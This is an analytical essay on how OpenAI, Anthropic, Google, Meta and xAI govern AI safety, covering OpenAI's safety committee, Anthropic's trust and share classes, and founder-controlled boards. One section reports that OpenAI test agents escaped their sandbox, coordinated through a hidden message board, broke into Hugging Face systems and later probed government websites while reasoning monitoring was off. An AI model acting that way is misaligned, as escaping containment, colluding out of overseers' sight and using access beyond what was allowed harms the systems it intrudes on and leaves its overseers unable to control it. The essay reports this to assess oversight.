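Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release it. The SSC can require more safeguards or stop the release. Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, describes the committee as having the final say.

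For example, the Safety Advisory Group might find in testing that a model can help a skilled hacker but falls short of the framework's most serious level. The group might recommend monitoring users' requests, and Altman might approve the launch. The committee could then ask how well the monitoring works, learn that it misses one attack in five, and tell the company to wait until that rate falls. The published agreements give Altman no power to overrule the committee.

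But the committee has to know about the one in five. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company regularly gives its board, plus anything else the board receives on safety and security. If managers keep a bad result from the company's directors, these rights don't entitle Kolter to it either. Boeing's board had the same weakness, because managers chose what it heard.

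The Foundation has another right that could make up for this. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore have its own engineers to test models and talk directly to the company's researchers. But the Foundation's board would have to ask for these engineers, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would pay for them.

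There is no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff for overseeing the company, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and as of September had no chief executive. All SSC members serve part-time. In court in May 2026, Taylor agreed that the nonprofit had no dedicated safety researchers, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the company "ensures safety".

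Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the Foundation's other job. That reading may be unfair to Taylor, who was answering a question about research staff, and it makes sense for most safety research to happen where the models are. But a committee that oversees researchers needs a few staff of its own who can check the research.

### The directors who joined in 2026

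David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share listing the month before, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and experience running large financial firms is clearly useful to a company about to have public shareholders. Both banks are also OpenAI customers, and OpenAI has profiled them on its website.

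Paul Christiano was appointed in September. He sits on the Foundation's board and on the SSC, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. From 2017 to 2021, he led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

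Christiano still works for the American government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job. This removes the most serious conflict of interest, because he won't test the models of a company he helps govern or those of its competitors. But the government loses his help with evaluations, which had been part of his work there.

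In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stresses that these are rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He writes that by joining he neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

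The Foundation explains that it wants people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Choosing someone with these views is good evidence that it meant this for at least one seat. Christiano also has the technical knowledge to notice when the people briefing him are being evasive, which few outside directors of any AI company could do.

Christiano's appointment seems meant to satisfy the states' demand for a second director who serves only the Foundation, but the two agreements differ slightly. Delaware requires at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's agreement calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Christiano wasn't a director in October 2025, so a strict reading might still require one of the existing directors to leave the company's board. OpenAI had also written that a second director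 would "transition" to the Foundation alone. But someone who has never sat on the company's board probably serves the purpose better, and California is unlikely to insist on an existing director.

His arrival brought the Foundation's board to eleven people, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo is the only director who voted to remove Altman in 2023 and still has a seat. Workers, users and the public choose none of the eleven. The Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board, so how much attention it pays to the distant future will depend on the kind of people each group of directors picks.

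### The committee in a difficult year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, had accused the company of betraying its mission. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted. We don't know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

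The two formal delays show that the committee is not purely decorative, and the requests for information probably also encouraged managers to prepare better. The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may never have asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The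 company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning wasn't running on these evaluations. It called the incident a warning shot and said the SSC would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

None of this involved releasing a model. The power to halt a release receives most of the attention, but it can't prevent damage that a model does during testing. The committee's remit also covers the development of models, so it could presumably have required the company to stop the tests or turn the monitoring on, but it would have needed to hear about the messages in May or June. Employees made the decision to carry on, and the mission-only duty binds only directors.

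In September, Not For Private Gain therefore marked OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty. This seems to be its weakest finding. An accident, even an avoidable one, doesn't show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, or that they considered the question at all. The second Boeing lawsuit failed for much the same reason.

The rest of the assessment is more useful because it shows how little outsiders can check. The assessment covers twenty commitments that OpenAI made to the states. Not For Private Gain rated five as met, including the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed that another eight were met, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The remaining seven were doubtful in some way or not yet due. The other two "potentially noncompliant" ratings were for the Foundation's lack of resources and the directors' business ties.

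The assessment comes from opponents of the restructuring. One signatory, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during the Musk case. Before the assessment, however, he told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new structure, that Kolter seemed a good choice, and that the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously and the committee could hire staff. The news about staffing since then has not been good.

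In August OpenAI paused some of its training and testing because Astra, its next model, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. It said that work on Astra now required its strictest security, and that much of it would stay paused until it met that standard. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began to release Astra in early September. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, and in August it promised a revision.

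It isn't clear what the SSC did in any of this. Not For Private Gain describes the pauses as the company's decisions. If the committee has the final say on releases, it must at least have let Astra go ahead, but its reasons aren't public. Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents by the time Christiano was appointed, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them, according to Сизов.

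Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests. It isn't clear from the press reports whether Altman or the committee made that decision, which matters for judging the structure. If Altman shelved the model himself, that reflects well on him but doesn't show what the committee would have done if he had wanted to go ahead. If the committee insisted, part-time directors stopped a flagship product of one of the most valuable companies in the world.

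The committee may have acted without saying so publicly. The public learned about the two earlier delays only because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. A committee may also have more influence over managers if it doesn't embarrass them in public. But outsiders can't tell whether it has any influence, and Christiano himself asks them to judge OpenAI by what they can verify. The agreement requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when the committee used its powers, how it heard about incidents and what staff it has. OpenAI could disclose all of this without revealing how its models work.

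### Three dismissed employees and an obscure council

In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the people who oversee safety there. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

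They deny leaking information about Astra's design to the press and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang writes that she accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. These are one side's claims in an employment dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals, and readers can't fairly reconstruct them from the dismissed employees' letter.

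Their broader complaint doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. They write that rules on outside contact were changing during the Hugging Face investigation, and that employees now have to guess what OpenAI allows. They ask the company to set out those rules clearly, to keep its promise to give outside evaluators regular access, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. Clear rules would also help the company protect the information it has to keep secret.

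Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council", and wrote that all three are responsible for overseeing safety. Very little about the council is public. The letter does not name the council's members or describe its powers, and the council doesn't appear in the agreements with the two states or in Not For Private Gain's review of them. It also seems to be separate from the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee, whose members meet the California attorney general's staff, and from the 2025 commission. Under the published agreements only the SSC can halt a release, so until OpenAI explains what the council does, outsiders have no reason to count it as a check on the company.

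Balesni says he discussed his work with board members as well as senior managers, so at least one researcher could reach directors without going through the chief executive. This is the kind of contact that Boeing's old board lacked, but it was informal and depended on employees feeling safe enough to use it. The agreements don't give the SSC an explicit say in hiring or dismissing safety staff. But the committee oversees the company's safety practices, and it could reasonably treat the sudden dismissal of three safety researchers as part of that role and ask managers for their reasons.

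## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, but Anthropic keeps its overseers separate from its board. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are outsiders who own no stake in Anthropic and don't run it. Their main power is to elect most of the company's directors and to remove them.

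Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the terms of the listing make that power weaker than it first appears.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust began with externalities, which are a deal's effects on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public can't bargain over the risk that an AI system causes a disaster. PBC status lets Anthropic's directors take that risk into account, but they still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder, with the job of making sure the company balances profit against its mission and the interests of people it affects.

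The idea had appeared in 2021 as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round. Two years later, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when the company consolidated them into one.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised, but the trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. Investors in the 2023 round and later ones got their own seat. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and thought a young company works best with few people to consult.

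The trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose their successors. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues explain that the short terms make the trustees re-evaluate each other often. That should help them remove a trustee who has stopped paying attention. It could also discourage a trustee from disagreeing with the others, because they can replace her within a year, after consulting the chief executive about her replacement.

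The trustees' rights to information look stronger than those of the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who mostly receives what OpenAI's board receives. Anthropic's trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though they have to know what to ask for. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

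The company must warn the trustees in advance of some major decisions, without being asked. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The warning doesn't give the trustees a veto, but it gives them time to talk to the directors or replace some of them.

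Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme events and stay out of ordinary business. For example, the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from theft by foreign states, rather than prioritizing being first to market.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work on security. Paul Christiano was known for his research on alignment. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, and Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Both organisations work on health in poor countries. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports projects in effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited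 money and time.

Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the American government's AI Safety Institute. Their seats stayed empty for more than a year. The three remaining trustees all came from charities, and none was a specialist in AI or national security.

Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the trust in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined in January 2026. In Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment, Shah said that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between states, and that the trust needed people who understood this.

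Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, also joined in 2026. In October the trust added Christopher Stubbs, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Shah was still chair, and Fontaine and Bernanke were still trustees. The trust has five places, so at most one of Bahl, Robinson and Cuéllar could still have been serving.

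So at least three of the five founding trustees had left within about three years, and the trustees' expertise had shifted from global health and AI safety towards security, economics and science. In its 2026 prospectus Anthropic still put AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees named above is known mainly for work on it. Christiano, the founding trustee known mainly for AI safety, now sits on the safety committee of Anthropic's main rival.

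Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The complaint seems partly fair. The trustees have to decide which candidates could follow a technical argument about a dangerous model, and what information to request from the company, so at least one trustee should probably be able to follow such an argument too. But trustees don't test models, and someone like Bernanke, who had to act during a crisis while banks were eager to reassure him, could be very good at recognising a director who can withstand pressure.

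### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. It amended the filing on November 2, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) recounts, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

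| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the founders, with a single share | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | No |
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
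| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders control the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who remains a member has one vote there, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides how to use the share. Four people can therefore cast 50.1% of the votes at a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion. That percentage doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

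The founders also hold ordinary shares. Financial Express reports that after the listing each held about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the vote on general matters while holding about 22% of the Class A stock.

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The argument has some merit, because the founders have worried about AI safety for much longer than the average investor and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But several of them also manage the company, so this arrangement lets them choose some of the people who are supposed to supervise them. Even after giving away 80% of a $20 billion stake, a founder would still have $4 billion that depends on the share price.

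Founder control protects Anthropic from an unwelcome buyer, because someone who bought its Class A shares wouldn't get the founders' votes or the trust's. By contrast, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its directors could hardly have refused his high price even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

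Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will switch to three classes with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Large American companies have mostly moved the other way, to electing every director each year. With staggered terms, a new majority of shareholders would normally need several annual elections to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the others. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the switch, so its greatest influence may come long after all its current members have left.

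### Who fills the seven seats

By October 2026 Anthropic's board had grown from five seats to seven. Loops worked out who had elected each director. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May.

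Press accounts of the board after the listing seem to contradict each other. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and the founders effectively control the other three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust fills only three seats outright and other shareholders fill three. In this account, the trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

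According to the registration statement, Class T directors form a majority of the board's authorised seats. That means at least four of the seven, so the seventh director must also be a Class T director. Anthropic also writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. Most likely, the trust has four seats but can't fill or empty one of them alone. The report of the consent rule is slightly less reliable, because Head Topics used AI to help rewrite an Associated Press story and got the founders' voting share slightly wrong.

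The founders will probably control the nominating committee, according to Head Topics, and The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make nominating decisions, but it exempts companies in which one holder, in this case the trust, can elect most of the board. The trust's power over the board therefore allows her to sit on the committee that can block the trust's fourth director.

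Suppose the trustees want to delay a powerful model by three months for more testing, and Dario Amodei disagrees. OpenAI's safety committee could require the delay, but Anthropic's trustees have to work through the directors. They can replace three of the seven at once with people who share their view. If the seventh director agrees, the board votes 4–3 for the delay. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust loses and can't remove that person without the committee's consent.

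The outcome then depends on one person whom both sides found acceptable. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and the two sides or their arbitrators agree on a third, who tends to be moderate. If they can't agree, the rules usually have an outside body appoint the third, so neither side gains much from being stubborn.

At Anthropic an empty seat could favour the founders. The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, as long as he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. If the listed company has kept this rule, a 3–3 split over the delay would end in Amodei's favour. The nominating committee could then strengthen the founders' position by rejecting candidates. There is no evidence that it intends to do this, but the situation is plausible, since the trust had only three directors on a board of six for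 months in 2026.

These rules would also matter in a dispute over the chief executive. The trust can't dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects can if all four agree. With the fourth seat empty, Amodei presumably couldn't use his extra vote to save his job, but the trust's three directors would still have only three of the six votes, one short of a majority.

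After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer was slightly too strong even at the time, because the trust was due to elect a majority of the board. It's closer to the truth now, because a majority against Amodei would have to include either someone the nominating committee had accepted or a director the founders had helped elect.

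### Who can end the trust

The original design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, on the theory that the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

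Anthropic didn't announce what the supermajorities were, so outsiders tried to work out the rules from the company's charter. A 2024 analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the charter's terms on the trust's stock required the approval of a set proportion of stockholders and at least 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the trust had filled its three seats, at least two of the directors it had elected would have had to agree.

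By October 2026, Loops had found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. The trust also seems to be a party to a separate voting agreement, which wasn't public either and could in principle constrain how it chooses directors. Loops wanted Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately, but thought it might do so as part of the listing.

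The criticism is fair. From 2023 on, Anthropic presented the trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety before profit when the two conflicted, but for most of that time nobody outside could check how easily stockholders could abolish the trust. Disclosing the size of the required supermajority would have revealed no obvious commercial secret.

Under the structure at listing, ending the trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. The first condition is strict. Four founders are enough to control the Class F share on ordinary matters, but a single founder who disagrees can save the trust. (Over several decades it will also matter whether founders who have left or died still count towards the seven, which NPR's description leaves open.)

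How hard the second condition is to meet depends on which shares count. If the Class F share counts, its 50.1% is already a majority, and the founders could end the trust on their own. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22% and would need roughly another 28% from other holders.

Two experienced readers of the structure think the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether a model was safe enough to release, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights. Mowshowitz likewise concluded from the registration statement that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock carries votes on only a few matters, probably including whether to end the trust. If so, abolishing the trust requires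 the support of both the founders and the employees.

This protects the trust well against outside investors. In 2024 the main worry about Anthropic was that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in it, would override its unusual structure. The company's strategic partners now mostly hold non-voting stock, and even public shareholders acting together have no power over the trust.

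It protects the trust much less against insiders. If five founders want to release a model and two think the trustees have a point, the trust survives. But all seven might sincerely believe that a delay would only help a less careful competitor. They have worked together for years, they mostly hear the same arguments, and each has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in stock. The insiders could remove the trust when everyone inside the company agrees, which is also when an independent view is most useful.

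Using the override to abolish a safety body during a safety dispute would be terrible publicity. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI themselves, and they might well refuse to go along. Even if nobody uses it, the override could influence the trustees, who may avoid fights they expect to lose.

A trust that nobody could overrule has its own dangers. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. Ben & Jerry's later announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and told Fortune (2026) that the brand's directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever,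 and "couldn't easily be removed".

Fried's concern is mostly about harm to the owners, but trustees whom nobody can remove could also hurt the mission. Five trustees might become careless, come to share the politics of a particular government, or block a release that would have saved many lives. Some override therefore seems sensible for a structure that Anthropic called an experiment. It's less clear that the founders should hold it, since the trust would most need to restrain them. A court, or a public official such as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's Foundation, would be slower but have no shares to protect.

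Anthropic would still have its duties as a PBC if the trust ended. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose if someone who isn't bound by the mission acquired the Class T stock. But the trust is the only body without a financial stake that can replace directors who neglect that purpose.

### Guardians whom no affected group chose

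Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen all the later ones. Users and the public elect none of them, so the trustees are much closer to independent directors than to representatives. Yet Anthropic justified the trust by arguing that the public bears the risks of AI and can't bargain over them, which is an obvious reason to give the public some say.

There is a reasonable case for letting trustees choose their own successors. Nobody knows how to hold an election among everyone AI might affect, and a trustee chosen by one organised group might care mostly about that group's immediate problems. Trustees who choose their own successors can also keep to a purpose for a long time, as the foundations that own large Danish companies have done.

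The trustees can also drift from their purpose, and outsiders have no formal way to stop them. The change from people who worked on global health to experts on security and economics may have been wise. It may also reflect what a fast-growing company with government customers finds useful, because the trustees have to consult Anthropic about appointments. A patients' group or a union that thought the trust had lost touch with ordinary people could complain in the newspapers, but it couldn't nominate anyone or enforce the trust agreement in court.

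Employees are the only affected group to which Anthropic has given formal votes of their own, through the Class E stock. As far as is publicly known, these votes don't let them elect a director. If the votes do cover ending the trust, employees have a say in whether it continues, though they have none in choosing its trustees, who are meant to protect the public's interests.

The trustees' lack of a financial stake is also a limited safeguard, because the directors they elect can hold shares. According to Financial Express, Hastings has rights to 9,410 Anthropic shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock at the listing. Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. Paying directors in shares is normal, and money in a charitable fund won't make Hastings richer. But the directors who vote on a launch may profit from it, which matters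 to anyone who supports the trust because its members don't.

### What the trust has done

The trust's only clearly visible acts are its appointments. It appointed Kreps in 2024, Hastings in May 2025, and Liddell and Narasimhan in 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell didn't mention the trust, but Loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have chosen him. The trust hasn't publicly removed a director.

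The trust made these appointments slowly. One of the charter's milestones for expanding the trust's power was $6 billion in funds raised. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024, according to figures that readers of the 2024 charter analysis collected, but only one of the directors then came from the trust. The trust gained its majority before the four-year limit in 2027, but for much of its early life it had a right to seats that it didn't use. Finding good directors takes time, and the trust itself was short of two members until the middle of 2025. But the delay gave the founders and investors more influence than intended while Anthropic grew enormously.

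The directors the trust chose resemble those of any large and successful company. When it appointed Hastings, Shah praised his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had served on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook. None of the trust's directors is an AI researcher. Boeing's board had a similar mix of talent before the 737 MAX crashes.

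Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust chose both its members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan is a particularly good fit, because a drug company must test a product and persuade a regulator before selling it, and he will have seen promising drugs fail late and at great expense. But both members serve part-time and, like OpenAI's committee, need their own technical help. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and those evaluators could brief the committee and the trustees directly.

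The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA. This could be its most important work. A chief executive who knows that the trustees can replace three directors has some reason to listen to them, and their private advice could change a launch plan without the public knowing. It's equally possible that the trustees hear polished presentations a few times a year and ask polite questions. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because they don't know what advice the trustees have given, what warnings the company has given them, or whether it has ever refused them information.

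Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitments will come when the public benefit becomes costly. That test may happen in private, but outsiders can more easily see who fills the trust's fourth seat, which was still empty in early October 2026. If it stays empty for long, or goes to a close friend of the founders, the trust's majority will be mainly nominal.

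## Google, Meta, xAI and the rules common to all developers

Google, Meta and xAI have nothing like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. Their founders hold most of the votes at the parent companies and can elect the directors, who oversee AI alongside search engines, social networks or rockets.

### Three boards that founders elect

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, control about 53% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten nominees for the board and classifies seven as independent, all except Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Two of the seven, the venture investors John Doerr and Ram Shriram, put money into Google when it was a start-up and have been directors since the late 1990s. Both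 meet the stock exchange's criteria for independence, but they are hardly outsiders after working with the founders for more than 25 years.

In October 2025 Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee met once that year. Its three members also make up the entire Audit Committee, which met thirteen times. On paper, they can investigate with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. They could therefore question the researchers who test Google's models without going through Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

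Alphabet's summary of the new committee's duties doesn't mention AI by name. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor association, urged shareholders to support a proposal to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, which failed in June along with the nine other shareholder proposals. Page and Brin held 53% of the votes, enough to defeat it by themselves.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has that power. He is chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. He has more than 61% of the votes and about 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the other eleven nominees as independent. Most of them run or invest in companies, including Stripe, Dropbox, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

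Meta splits oversight of AI between two committees. The audit and privacy committee checks whether products, including generative AI, comply with the law. The risk and strategy committee, which met twice in 2025, reviews new technology and advises on balancing growth against risk. One of its four members is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 manifesto that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had slowed it down are "a form of murder". He understands the technology well but seems unlikely to call for a delay.

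Under a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), members of Meta's audit and privacy committee must meet special standards of independence and competence. Only a committee of independent directors can recommend appointing or removing them. The audit and privacy committee also oversees the choice of an outside assessor, who reviews Meta's privacy programme every two years. The settlement covers privacy, not dangerous AI, but it shows that a government can require independent oversight on a company's board without taking away the founder's votes.

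SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026 and filed to list its own shares that spring. Before the listing, Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), an association of large American investors, objected that holders of Class B shares would elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share existed. Musk owns most of these shares, and only their holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal would require his own vote, as Fortune (2026) points out.

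SpaceX, xAI's parent company, said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, including the exemption from having a majority of independent directors. The directors named in IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* include the chief financial officer, several venture investors and Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, one of xAI's main competitors. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024.

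Workers, users and the public do not choose any directors at these companies. Alphabet's nominating committee looks for people who can represent "the balanced, best interests of our shareholders as a whole", and people who are not shareholders have no formal way to propose a candidate.

Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's control by saying that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This argument is serious because a founder whom nobody can dismiss can delay a product or fund safety research for years without worrying about the next annual meeting. Zuckerberg is 42 and could still be running Meta in thirty years, by which time other companies will have changed their directors several times. But he could also stick with a bad idea for just as long. If he misjudges a risk, the eleven independent directors can argue with him or resign, but he can replace them if they try to dismiss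 him.

### Two attempts at outside oversight

DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now Google's main AI division, tried for years to get a governing structure of its own. When it was bought in 2014, its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members. The founders then negotiated for a separate legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

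According to the newspaper, DeepMind's founders had considered a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. This could have transferred the final say over the technology to people outside Google's management. DeepMind never published who those people would be or who would choose them. Google kept control, and an ethics board made up mostly of its senior executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

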